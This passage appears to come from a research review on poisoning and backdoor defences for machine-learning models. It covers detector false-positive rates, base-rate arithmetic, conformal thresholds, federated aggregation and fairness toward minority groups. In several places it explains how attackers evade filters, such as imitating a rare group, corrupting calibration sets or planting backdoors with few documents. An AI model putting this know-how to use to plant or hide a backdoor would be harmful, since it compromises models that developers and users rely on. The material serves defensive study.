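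Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues then tried to get both kinds of protection at once. They used EPIc to flag likely poison in Waterbirds and stopped JTT from boosting the flagged pictures. The earlier they stopped EPIc, the more of the minority it spared, but the more poison it left for JTT to boost. Bringing attack success below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points. When they gave JTT an exact list of the poisoned pictures, it reached a worst-group accuracy of over 80% with attack success below 1%. Both aims can therefore be met in this dataset if there is a way to tell poisoned pictures from minority ones.

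They also tested the run-time detector STRIP, which overlays an input with other images and measures how uncertain the model's answers become, because a trigger should keep forcing the same confident answer. No threshold caught inputs with the trigger without also catching clean ones. The researchers suspect that the strong regularisation used to help small groups makes the model uncertain about all inputs. Another, simpler reason may be that the backdoor in JTT-trained Waterbirds models worked only about a fifth of the time, and STRIP can't detect a trigger that doesn't control the answer. STRIP's failure here isn't specific to minority data.

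### How the loss depends on a group's share

EPIc's results changed with the number of minority pictures. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) varied the minority's share instead. Its filter is meant to protect privacy by removing examples that a model would otherwise memorise, but it works much like a poisoning filter. It scores each example, for instance by the size of its gradient or how strongly the model prefers another label, and drops the highest scorers at intervals during training. In one test, it removed about three-quarters of 500 deliberately mislabelled CIFAR-10 images.

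To see who else it removed, they used a version of MNIST in which the model has to tell even digits from odd ones. Most even digits are red and most odd digits blue, and the minority in each class has the other colour:

| Majority's share of each class | Minority removed, even digits | Minority removed, odd digits | Majority removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.1–1.2% |
| 95% | 27.6% | 21.4% | 0.3–0.6% |
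| 90% | 12.2% | 8.6% | 0.5–0.8% |
| 75% | 4.3% | 3.2% | 0.8–1.1% |

Multiplying these rates by the size of each group shows that the filter removed about 1.6% or 1.7% of each class in every row. The make-up of the data determined which digits were deleted but barely changed how many. A minority of 0.5% was less than a third the size of the deleted portion, and the filter removed all of it. A minority of 25% lost few of its members, although they still made up between half and two-thirds of the deleted digits.

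Modi and colleagues regard some of this as unavoidable for any method that limits memorisation. When they audited a model trained without the filter, they could detect whether a minority digit was in the training data far more easily than they could for a majority digit. This fits Feldman's argument that a model has to memorise examples from rare groups to get them right. But a poisoning filter needs to stop only the memorisation that helps an attacker, so other filters may not have the same bias.

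### Federated learning

In federated learning, the server filters or limits whole updates, so an honest client may lose influence because of a few unusual examples. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared several defences with plain averaging. Taking the median of each parameter lowered worst-group accuracy by 23.7 points, while overall accuracy rose by 0.2. The trimmed mean lowered worst-group accuracy by 45.7 points and overall accuracy by 10.6. SparseFed, which applies only the largest changes to the model in each round, lowered worst-group accuracy by between 43 and 55 points, with standard deviations above 20.

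In the tests of the median and the trimmed mean, the researchers spread the data evenly across clients, so no client stood out by holding a rare group. Excluding unusual clients therefore can't explain those losses. A few rare pictures may push a parameter far in one client's update and hardly at all in another's, and a median or trimmed mean discards such extremes.

The earlier *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) showed that a defence can exclude every update from an honest client. It tested Krum, which adds up each update's distances to its nearest neighbours and adopts only the update with the smallest total. In a simulation with CIFAR-10 and 200 clients, ten of the honest clients also held photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which don't occur in CIFAR-10. Krum never selected an update from any of these ten during training. Multi-Krum, which averages several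 of the most central updates, occasionally did, but only when more than one of them took part in the same round.

Krum accepts only one update per round, so most clients seldom contribute to the shared model. A second experiment by Wang and colleagues shows the effect of this exclusion more directly. They divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 90 clients and gave one honest client 588 extra, correctly labelled photographs of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum kept rejecting that client's updates, and the shared model remained poor at recognising those planes. Without a defence, the client could contribute, and accuracy was more even across clients.

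The Multi-Krum result suggests that having more members protects a rare group here too, if those members appear together. An honest client with unusual data looks less isolated when another client has the same kind of data, but two attackers would also make each other look less isolated.

Other studies report similar harm on different data. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning*, from 2021, found that a backdoor defence called RLR made the attack much less successful but the model more biased, and that the bias grew as the clients' data differed more. *On the Hidden Costs of Fairness in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* tested six defences in networks without a central server, on three image datasets. All six made the model less fair across groups than weighted averaging did, even without an attack.

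Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, found that defences didn't always disadvantage small participants, though these simulations might suggest that they do. The study used medical data that really came from different hospitals or regions. It measured how much influence each participant had on the shared model when none of them was malicious but the server still guarded against one attacker.

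In the heart disease data, the smallest of the four hospitals, a Swiss one with 30 training patients, had 49% to 66% of the influence it would have had under equal averaging. For breast cancer and skin lesions, most of the rules reduced the influence of larger participants. In the skin data, one centre held 53% of the images, and the median cut its influence to less than half of an equal share. The smallest centre gained influence, and under a related rule, the geometric median, accuracy on its own images was 91.3%, compared with 76.6% under equal averaging.

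The rules discounted whichever participant sent the most unusual updates. In the heart data that was the smallest hospital, but in the other two datasets the larger participants' updates tended to be further from the rest. Reducing a participant's influence didn't always lower accuracy. With the median rule, the Swiss hospital's influence fell by half, yet accuracy at the worst-served hospital rose from 66.6% to 69.8%.

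Weighting hospitals by their number of patients changed this. In the heart data, the weighted median gave the Swiss hospital no influence, and accuracy at the worst-served hospital fell to 58.8%, compared with 63.0% for a weighted average. A small group can therefore lose influence because its updates are unusual or because the server weights hospitals by patient count, and these causes need different remedies. Malkani used simple models, and each dataset had only four to six participants, so the correlations between size and influence are based on few data points.

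### Activations, language and people

EPIc compares gradients and JTT uses the model's mistakes, whereas other filters score activations. There is little direct evidence of how activation-based filters affect minority data. The closest test involves GEORGE's smallest cluster, and it covers only one attack on one dataset.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, tested activation clustering on data in which whole classes were rare, along with two other detectors. ASSET compares the training data with a trusted set, and SCALE-UP checks whether a prediction survives when the pixel values are multiplied. They made nine of the ten MNIST digits rarer and rarer, and relabelled poisoned examples of these as the common digit. Each cell gives the share of poison detected, followed by the false positive rate:

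| Common digit to each rare digit | Activation clustering | ASSET | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 61.8% / 10.4% | 88.1% / 38.0% | 98.9% / 17.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 57.2% / 8.9% | 97.5% / 53.1% | 100.0% / 56.8% |
| 100 to 1 | 31.5% / 0.8% | 33.3% / 52.7% | 100.0% / 84.3% |
| 200 to 1 | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.2% |

As the imbalance grew, activation clustering's false positive rate fell because the method flagged fewer examples overall, including fewer poisoned ones. SCALE-UP flagged more harmless examples as the imbalance grew, but at the most extreme ratio it flagged almost nothing.

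These averages don't show which digits were flagged. At 100 to 1, the nine rare digits together make up about 8% of the data. If the rates cover the whole training set, activation clustering's 0.8% could mean that it flagged nearly 10% of the rare digits, while SCALE-UP's 84.3% means that it must have flagged more than four-fifths of the common digit too. A filter that works class by class also handles a rare class more easily than a rare group inside a common class, because it at least compares the members of a rare class with one another.

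Most tests of activation filters also report false positives only as a single total. For example, the detector in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* flagged 3% of clean CIFAR-10 images in some runs, and these could be rare images or a random selection. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends evaluating backdoor screening within harmless subgroups because false positives may exclude legitimate data from an unusual subgroup.

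There is even less evidence on language. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested AFR, another method that gives neglected examples more weight, under a subpopulation attack. With 1% poison, AFR had higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training (78.4% versus 70.0%), but also higher attack success (14.4% versus 5.3%). They identify the data as MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, in the text but as CelebA in the results caption. Even if the data was MultiNLI, AFR gives examples more weight and doesn't delete any, so the experiment doesn't show how a poisoning filter affects a dialect or a rare language.

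These experiments also provide little evidence about demographic groups. A waterbird in front of a forest stands in for a minority, but only its background is unusual. The digits that Modi and colleagues coloured red and blue are even more artificial. CelebA shows real people, but its smallest group is defined by sex and hair colour, not by ethnicity, disability or age. The hospitals in the medical study are real, but each treats a mixture of patients, so a defence could be fair to every hospital while failing the same kind of patient in all of them. However, Malkani cites earlier work by Touat and Bouchenak, who found demographic unfairness under robust aggregation in tabular datasets.

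## Base rates, thresholds and the cost of false alarms

A detector with a 1% false positive rate raises about 10,000 false alarms when it checks a million harmless inputs. If there are only a few attacks among them, nearly all the alarms are false, even if the detector catches every attack. Overlooking this is known as the base-rate fallacy.

### Why most alarms are false

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The example is a small network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions affect ten records each, so attacks account for a share π = 0.00002 of the records. Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

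P(attack | alarm) = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR),

where TPR is the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate.

Even if the software caught every intrusion, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean that only 66% of alarms were real. If it caught 70% of intrusions, 58% of alarms would be real. The false positive rate matters much more than the detection rate. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be real even with perfect detection. The published false positive rates Axelsson found for anomaly detectors were all at least ten times too high for this network.

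The same arithmetic applies to triggers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a language model receives a million inputs, ten of which contain a trigger. Another 10,000 come from a rare but valid group, such as people who write in an uncommon dialect. The detector catches 95% of the triggers and flags 1% of harmless inputs overall, but 40% of those from the rare group:

| | Inputs | Flagged | Share flagged |
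|---|---|---|---|
| With a trigger | 10 | 9.5 | 95% |
| Rare but valid group | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% |
| Other harmless inputs | 989,990 | 6,000 | 0.6% |

About one alarm in 1,050 is real. The rare group accounts for 1% of the inputs but 40% of the false alarms. For half of all alarms to be real, the overall false positive rate would have to be a thousand times lower, about 1 in 100,000.

An alarm is also weaker evidence of an attack when the input belongs to the rare group. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which is about 157 for most inputs (95% divided by 0.6%) but only 2.4 for the rare group (95% divided by 40%). If triggers are equally common in both, about one alarm in 640 is real outside the rare group and one in 42,000 inside it. A reviewer who treats all alarms alike will spend 40% of the time on alarms that are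 almost no evidence of an attack.

### How much of what a filter deletes is poison

Filters for training data often work with a higher base rate of poison, at least in experiments, where it commonly makes up 1% of the data or more. But a rule that deletes a fixed number of examples can still delete mostly clean ones. When Tran and colleagues' rule deletes 3,750 images from CIFAR-10 to remove at most 250 poisoned ones, no more than 6.7% of the deletions are correct.

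If only one of K classes contains poison and the defender filters all of them, at most 1/(1.5K) of the deleted examples are poisoned. This maximum is 0.67% with 100 classes and 0.07% with 1,000, but two-thirds if the defender knows which class to filter. If the attacker planted only half as many examples as the defender allowed for, these maximums halve.

The filter reaches this maximum only if it finds all the poison. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) tested it on an attack designed to make poison hard to find. The attack altered correctly labelled images very slightly, so that a person would see nothing wrong but the network's activations would resemble those for images from a different class with a trigger added. The trigger never appeared in the training data.

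They ran the attack on ten pairs of ImageNet classes. In each pair, the targeted class held 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, and they specified which class the filter should examine. The filter flagged 135 of the 900 images in each targeted class. For eight pairs, none of the flagged images was poisoned, and for the other two, 55 and 8 were. Over all ten pairs, 4.7% of the flagged images were poisoned, compared with the 11% expected from picking images at random.

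More recent tests report high false positive rates for several other detectors. Lin and colleagues compared twelve detectors with their own, RPP, which adds random noise to an image and flags it if the model's predicted probabilities barely change. They expect a trigger to keep forcing the same answer despite the noise. These are the results for five methods on CIFAR-10, with a simple patch as the trigger and one class twice as common as the others. The last column uses Bayes' theorem to work out how many of the flags would be correct in a dataset with 1% poison:

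| Detector | Poison detected | False positive rate | Correct flags at 1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 55.6% | 1.2% | 32% |
| RPP | 96.7% | 3.2% | 23% |
| STRIP | 90.2% | 18.9% | 5% |
| Activation clustering | 56.1% | 16.1% | 3% |
| SCALE-UP | 95.8% | 44.0% | 2% |

Spectral signatures had the lowest false positive rate, so its flags would be correct most often, but it missed nearly half of the poison. The poison it missed could be enough to keep a backdoor working, so it isn't necessarily the best defence. When the common class was 100 times as large as the others, its false positive rate rose to 5.3% and it found only 30% of the poison, so about 5% of its flags would be correct.

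Whether a developer can tolerate so many wrong deletions depends on which examples the filter removes. Tran and colleagues deleted at least 7.5% of CIFAR-10 and lost little accuracy, but the same number of deletions would do more damage if they came from a small group.

### A threshold that takes costs into account

A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be worth using, because a missed attack may do far more harm than a false alarm. Let C_miss and C_false be the two costs. For an input with outlier score s, flagging is the cheaper choice on average when

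P(attack | s) · C_miss > P(harmless | s) · C_false.

By Bayes' theorem, the ratio of the two probabilities equals L(s) · π/(1 − π). Here π is the share of inputs that are attacks, and L(s) is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times as common the score s is among attacks as among harmless inputs. The detector should therefore flag an input if

L(s) > (1 − π)/π · C_false/C_miss.

In the invented case, the odds against an attack are about 100,000 to 1. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should flag only scores that are at least 100 times as common among attacks as among harmless inputs. If a miss is 100,000 times as bad, it should flag any score that is more common among attacks.

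Many detectors only report whether they flagged an input, not its score. The best policy then depends on where the cost ratio C_miss/C_false falls:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Below about 1,050 | Ignore the alarms |
| About 1,050 to 2 million | Act on the alarms |
| Above about 2 million | Treat every input as suspect |

The upper limit comes from the inputs that the detector passes. About one in 2 million of these still contains a trigger. These figures hold only if acting on an input always prevents the harm.

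Acting on an alarm is worthwhile for most inputs if a miss does more than about 640 times as much harm as a false alarm, but for the rare group the ratio must exceed about 42,000. If a miss does as much harm as 10,000 false alarms, the least harmful policy is to act on alarms about other inputs and ignore those about the rare group.

But an attacker who learns of this policy can imitate the group. If all ten triggered inputs appear to come from its members, the odds of an attack within the group rise to 1 in 1,000, and acting on alarms there is worthwhile when the ratio is above about 420. The defender therefore can't treat π as fixed, because it depends partly on which alarms the defender ignores.

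A defence can reduce accuracy even when there is no attack. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) presents HARVEY, a method that isolates poisoned training examples, and reports its effect on clean data. With one network for German traffic signs, accuracy fell from 97.42% to 96.12%, so errors rose by half. With a different network on CIFAR-10, it fell by only 0.08 percentage points. If one dataset in a hundred is poisoned, a developer who always uses the defence loses accuracy on 99 clean datasets for every attack it might stop. The figures cover all test images together, so they don't show whether rare signs account for more of the errors.

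### When a miss would be catastrophic

The case for accepting false alarms is strongest when a single missed trigger could kill someone, for instance by making a car ignore a stop sign. Suppose someone checks every flagged input in the invented case at $5 each. The review costs about $50,000 per million inputs and stops 9.5 of the ten attacks, or roughly $5,300 per attack stopped. This is a small price for preventing a fatal crash, even though more than 99.9% of the alarms are false, so low precision alone is not a good reason to object to the detector.

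The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise the real alarm among a thousand false ones. Axelsson cites studies of power stations, factories and ships which suggest that most operators stop trusting an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false. No one had run such experiments on computer security at the time. If reviewers in the invented case came to expect false alarms and dismissed half of the real ones, the detector and reviewers together would stop 47.5% of the attacks instead of 95%. Lowering the threshold to catch the remaining triggers could then make matters worse by adding to the reviewers' workload.

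*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma. Acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. The paper proposes policies based on waiting times as a compromise. Responses milder than deletion or refusal also affect when it is worth acting on a signal, because they reduce the harm from a false alarm.

If the cost of a miss is high enough, the detector becomes unnecessary. In the invented case, this happens above a cost ratio of about 2 million, where the policy with the lowest total cost is to check every input, flagged or not. A developer who believes the stakes are that high needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on recognising triggers, or should not use the model for that purpose.

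False alarms can also be catastrophic. If a filter deletes the few scans of a rare cancer from a hospital's training data, the model may miss that cancer in later patients. A developer who gives a huge weight to missed poison and almost none to deleted data ignores the harm to these patients. For such examples, C_miss/C_false may be close to 1 even in an application where lives depend on stopping attacks.

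### Guarantees on the false positive rate

Defenders rarely know how common attacks are or how attacks will score, so they often set the threshold from clean data alone. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique based on ranking examples, lets them do this without assuming that scores follow a particular distribution.

Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, use it for a detector that screens inputs to a finished model. The defender needs n clean examples, 1,000 by default, and a limit α on the false positive rate. The detector scores each example by a version of the Mahalanobis distance that remains stable when there are few examples for estimating the covariance. It then sets the threshold so that a share

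1 − α + √(log(2/δ)/(2n))

of the clean examples score below it. The extra square-root term is a safety margin for the luck of the draw. With probability at least 1 − δ, the false positive rate on new clean inputs is then at most α.

The guarantee applies only if α is larger than the safety margin. With 1,000 clean examples and δ = 5%, the margin is about 4.3%, so the defender can't guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1%. Guaranteeing that rate would take about 18,400 clean examples. To guarantee a limit of 5% with 1,000 examples, the defender has to set the threshold so that it flags only about seven of them.

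The detector has no matching guarantee that it will catch attacks. Xian and colleagues point out that it tests whether an input comes from the clean distribution, not whether the input contains a trigger, and that nobody can prove a detection rate without assumptions about the triggers. Detection was usually good in their experiments, with an AUROC of at least 0.92 against each of ten attacks on CIFAR-10, but the AUROC fell to 0.71 against one attack on traffic signs.

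The guarantee also requires new clean inputs to come from the same distribution as the clean examples, and it limits only their average false positive rate. If a group makes up a share p of clean inputs, its own false positive rate can be as high as α/p, or 100% if α is larger than p. With α = 5%, a detector could flag half of a group that makes up 10% of clean inputs. In a collection like CelebA, where 0.9% of the photographs show blond men, it could flag all of them and add only 0.9 percentage points to the average rate.

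RPP uses conformal prediction to set its threshold from clean calibration examples. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that these examples may be unrepresentative, and that false positives may then be uneven across classes, especially for under-represented groups.

Even the average false positive rate can exceed the limit. With 100 calibration examples and a target of 5%, RPP's expected false positive rate should be at most about 6%. Lin and colleagues measured rates between 5.9% and 29.6% on versions of CIFAR-10, and between 10.9% and 24.3% on ten classes of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs in which some species are naturally rare. These are averages over several runs, so bad luck with the calibration set probably doesn't explain them.

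One possible cause is that RPP trains a model on the images it inspects but not on the calibration examples. The model may give steadier answers on clean images it has trained on, and RPP treats steady answers as a sign of poison. The calibration examples would then not be comparable with the images RPP inspects.

### Thresholds in a new setting

A change in the kind of input can have the same effect. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector that compares a language model's output with the predictions of a smaller draft model. Low agreement may mean that a trigger has activated a backdoor. The main source of false positives was clean requests on which the models naturally agreed less, mostly those with short answers. A threshold chosen for long reports could therefore produce many false alarms when people start asking questions with short answers. The paper recommends setting the threshold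 separately for each type of use or updating it continually.

Detectors that examine whole models can mistake an unusual training method for an attack. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. Its threshold is the highest score among a set of clean models. All the models used to measure its false positive rate had the same training settings. In a test on models with other settings, it flagged two of six clean ones. Both had trained in steps a quarter of the usual size, and both scored only 5% or 6% above the threshold. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false positives, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that test.

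Retraining a network with the same data and settings can change a detector's false positive rate. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, the detector raised false alarms on clean CIFAR-10 in two of five training runs, so a defender who tested only one of the other three networks would have measured a false positive rate of zero. The paper suggests that some networks may have learned to separate out visual subclasses or near-duplicate images within a label, which activation clustering flagged as poison.

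### Calibrating each group separately

A defender can limit the false positive rate in a group by setting a separate threshold from clean examples of that group. Whether groups should have equal error rates is a question of fairness, but any limit for a small group requires enough data from it.

The number of clean examples a defender needs follows from the reasoning in Lin and colleagues' proof. If a new clean example comes from the same distribution as n calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The strictest useful threshold is the most extreme calibration score, which the new example exceeds with probability 1/(n + 1). To flag at most 1% of a group on average, the defender therefore needs at least 99 clean examples from it. With fewer, the defender can keep to 1% only by flagging no examples in the group on the basis of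 the score.

This limit holds on average over many possible calibration sets, but a defender has only one. With 99 examples, there is a 14% chance that the actual rate for the group is above 2%. For 95% confidence that the rate is no more than 1%, the defender needs 299 examples. The formula of Xian and colleagues requires 18,400 because its safety margin covers every possible threshold, while the ranking argument covers only the most extreme score.

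Finding even 99 examples can be difficult. A defender who picked clean CelebA photographs at random would need about 11,000 to get 99 of blond men, or about 33,000 to get 299. For a group that makes up one input in 10,000, getting 99 examples would take almost a million inputs. A defender who knows where to find members of the group can collect examples directly, but must then decide in advance which groups to protect and identify their members among incoming inputs.

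Protecting a group in this way also makes triggers harder to catch within it. Suppose that scores in the invented case follow bell curves of equal width. Reducing the rare group's false positive rate from 40% to 1% would require a much higher threshold for its members. If triggered inputs scored the same whichever group they appeared to come from, the detector would then catch only about a third of those that looked like the rare group's inputs, down from 95%. The loss would be smaller if adding a trigger to the group's already unusual inputs raised their scores further.

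Small calibration sets are also easy to corrupt. When the threshold is the highest of 99 calibration scores, one triggered example in the set can raise it enough to let similar triggers through. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) studied a comparable attack on a tool that looks for backdoors in ordinary software by checking a program's behaviour against a reference collection. Adding 100 poisoned inputs to the collection almost halved the detection rate, to 54% for individual code changes and 46% for new releases. A hardened version of the tool removed all the poisoned inputs and restored detection, but the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 3% for code changes and from 4% to 18% for releases.

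## What it means for a detector to treat groups fairly

Setting a separate threshold for each group can give every group the same false positive rate. But fairness could also mean flagging the same share of each group, catching the same share of attacks in each, or having the same share of flags be correct in each. These aims conflict when attacks are more common in one group than in another, and the attacker controls how common they are in each group.

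### Five criteria

For a filter that removes poisoned training examples, treating two groups fairly could mean any of the following:

- **Equal flag rates:** the filter flags the same share of each group, so P(flagged | group) is the same for both.
- **Equal false positive rates:** it flags the same share of each group's harmless examples, P(flagged | harmless, group).
- **Equal detection rates:** it flags the same share of each group's poisoned examples, P(flagged | poisoned, group).
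- **Equal precision:** the same share of its flags is correct in each group, P(poisoned | flagged, group).
- **Equal accuracy after filtering:** a model trained on the remaining data is equally accurate on new examples from each group.

All but the last of these also apply to a detector that screens inputs for triggers. A defender can check flag rates on any dataset with group labels, but checking detection rates or precision requires knowing which examples are poisoned.

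Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has placed 100 poisoned examples in a large group and 100 in a small one. The filter has the same error rates in both:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Poisoned | 100 (1%) | 100 (10%) |
| Poisoned and flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless and flagged | 495 | 45 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
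| Flag rate | 5.85% | 13.5% |
| Precision | 15% | 67% |
| Poisoned share of the remaining data | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The filter flags the minority group more than twice as often as the majority group, and its flags in the minority group are correct more than four times as often. This difference in precision comes from the base rates, meaning the share of each group that is poisoned. If the detection and false positive rates are the same for both groups, precision can be the same only if the base rates are also the same or the filter makes no false alarms.

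Forcing one of the other criteria to hold would make the filter commit more errors on the minority. If it flagged only 5.85% of the minority, the same share as of the majority, it would flag 58 examples and miss at least 42 of the 100 poisoned ones. If it lowered the minority's threshold until precision fell to the majority's 15%, it would flag at least 495 of the minority's 900 harmless examples.

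Equal detector error rates across groups don't guarantee that the trained model will be equally accurate for each group. After filtering, the share of poison in the minority's data is about eleven times the share in the majority's. A model can also do badly on a small group without any filtering, as one did on blond men in CelebA, so a developer has to compare models trained with and without the filter to see what the filter changed.

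The most relevant fairness criterion depends on where the detector is used. At run time, honest users care about their chance of being refused, which is the false positive rate. A training filter affects people mainly through the finished model, so the model's accuracy after filtering is a better measure of harm than the number of examples removed.

### How FairOD works

Researchers began working on fair outlier detection around 2020, mostly with fraud, credit and policing in mind. Davidson and Ravi (2020) proposed a framework for measuring how fair a detector's results are after it has run. In *Fair Outlier Detection*, Deepak P and Abraham (2020) modified a detector, the local outlier factor (LOF), to make its results less skewed towards particular groups. LOF compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. *Deep Clustering based Fair Outlier Detection* (2021) added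 a measure of how much detection accuracy differs between groups, alongside a measure of the mix of groups among the likely outliers.

In *FairOD*, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020) argue that ordinary detectors treat rare examples as risky even when they aren't. Their method aims to flag each group at the same rate, which they justify by luck egalitarianism, the view that people shouldn't be worse off because of circumstances they didn't choose. A defender could equalize the rates by ranking each group separately and flagging the top 5%, but would then need to know the group of every new example. FairOD uses group labels only during training, because using them to make decisions is unlawful in some settings, such as employment.

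FairOD trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each example and then tries to reconstruct it. The outlier score is the squared reconstruction error, s(x) = ‖x − G(x)‖², where G(x) is the reconstruction. Training minimises

L = α · L_base + (1 − α) · L_SP + γ · L_GF.

L_base is the total reconstruction error. L_SP is the absolute correlation between outlier scores and group membership, so reducing it pushes the groups' flag rates closer together. L_GF penalises changes from the ranking an ordinary autoencoder gives within each group, with most weight on the top of the ranking. The constants α and γ set the balance between the three terms.

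The last term in FairOD's objective rewards keeping the ordinary detector's ranking. Without it, the detector could equalise flag rates by finding real outliers in one group and flagging members of the other at random. The term prevents this only if the ordinary detector already ranks each group correctly. If the ordinary detector ranks a group's valid but unusual examples as more anomalous than the poison, the objective rewards keeping that mistake.

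Shekhar and colleagues tested FairOD on two synthetic and four real datasets, in which the majority was four times as large as the minority. In three of the real datasets, the groups were also real. Each cell below gives the figure for the majority, followed by the minority:

| Data and minority | Flag rate, ordinary detector | Flag rate, FairOD | AUROC, FairOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, African-American dialect | 3.7% / 10.2% | 4.9% / 5.3% | 0.57 / 0.57 |
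| Income records, women | 3.6% / 4.3% | 5.0% / 5.1% | 0.64 / 0.64 |
| Credit card clients, aged 25 or under | 4.5% / 6.4% | 4.7% / 6.6% | 0.74 / 0.75 |

FairOD nearly eliminated the gap for tweets and income records but not for credit card clients. In the Twitter data, where the outliers were abusive tweets, it ranked an abusive tweet above a harmless one only 57% of the time. Most of its flags were therefore probably wrong in both groups, and it had mainly spread the false alarms more evenly between them.

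The researchers also sampled these three datasets so that exactly 5% of each group were outliers. A perfect detector would therefore flag every group at the same rate, which it wouldn't do if one group had a larger share of outliers than another.

Shekhar and colleagues also prove that if a detector flags every group at the same rate and does better than random selection, then in at least one group, outliers make up a larger share of the flagged examples than of the group as a whole. A developer who trains a second detector on the flagged examples would therefore teach it an exaggerated outlier rate for that group.

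### When the attacker chooses the group

The assumption that all groups have equal outlier rates fails when data is poisoned, because an attacker has no reason to spread the poison evenly. In the CelebA experiment, more than half of the pictures of men labeled blond were poisoned. A filter that flagged 5% of each group, with groups defined by sex and label, would have caught less than a tenth of the poison.

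The spectral signatures filter of Tran and colleagues imposes equal flag rates across classes rather than groups, since it deletes the same number of images from each class. On CIFAR-10, with 375 deletions per class and 250 poisoned images in one class, even a score that ranked every poisoned image above the clean ones would delete 7.5% of the clean images in each unpoisoned class, three times the 2.5% deleted from the poisoned class.

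In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) used simulated data to test what happens when groups have different outlier rates. They created two groups of 1,000 with equal outlier rates, then removed true outliers from one. All four detectors, including FairOD, had lower precision in that group because the share they flagged exceeded its true outlier rate. By the same reasoning, a poisoning filter's flags are less accurate in the group the attacker avoids. If the attacker concentrates on the majority, requiring equal flag rates makes the filter flag clean minority examples.

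When one group shrank but its outlier rate stayed the same, LOF flagged fewer of the group's members if the outliers formed a cluster, because they made one another look normal. Isolation forest, which scores points by how easily random cuts separate them from the rest, flagged more. FairOD stayed fair in this test, so it corrects for a group's size better than for a difference in true outlier rates.

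Ding and colleagues also define a detector as fair if its decision depends only on features that are evidence of what it is meant to detect. Examples with the same evidence then get the same result whatever their group, though rates can still differ between groups. In CelebA, the evidence would be the white square. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't apply this standard directly, but it describes the aim better than a requirement of equal rates does.

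Attackers can also get by with less poison if they choose their target group carefully. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much poison it takes to make a classifier misclassify at least half of a group. They attacked 2,736 groups in the Adult dataset, a collection of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attack needed poison equal to 7% of the clean training set for women in clerical jobs recorded as "not in family", but only 2% for those recorded as "unmarried". The two groups were of similar size, and a model trained on clean data classified both perfectly.

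Group size didn't predict how hard an attack would be, and neither did the clean model's accuracy on the group. The best predictor was the loss difference

L(target model) − L(clean model),

where L is the loss on the clean training data and the target model is one that misclassifies the group but otherwise fits the data as well as possible. A small difference means that a model can get the group wrong without doing much worse elsewhere, so the rest of the data does little to counteract the attack.

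A defender could use the loss difference to decide which groups need closer checks, but computing it requires clean data. The experiments used only linear classifiers, so the result may not carry over to neural networks. At least for linear classifiers, a rule that treats every small group as especially vulnerable would protect the wrong groups.

### Should minorities have looser thresholds?

The objection to looser thresholds for minorities is that attackers can exploit them by placing poisoned examples in those groups. If scores in the invented example follow bell curves of equal width, reducing the minority's false positive rate from 5% to 1% spares 36 harmless examples but lets through 17 more poisoned ones. If the attacker then moves all 200 poisoned examples into the minority and their scores stay the same, about 55 get through, compared with 20 at the 5% rate.

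The damage may also reach people outside the group. A trigger in anyone's input can activate a backdoor planted through one group's data, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant one. A language with a few thousand documents could contain that many poisoned ones, so even a small exemption from detection could put every user at risk.

The clearest evidence that protecting minority groups can help an attacker comes from Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, who assume that the attacker knows which groups are easiest for the model to learn. On CelebA, their backdoor almost never worked until JTT, a method meant to help minority groups, boosted the poisoned examples too. But JTT repeated each suspicious example 50 times, whereas a detector with a looser threshold would leave it in the data once. The experiment shows that favouring examples that look like minorities can be dangerous,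 but the risk of merely keeping them is smaller than its results suggest.

The argument for looser thresholds is that strict ones harm honest members. The detector deletes their data or refuses their requests, and the resulting model then makes more mistakes on them, as EPIc's results on the smallest CelebA sample suggest.

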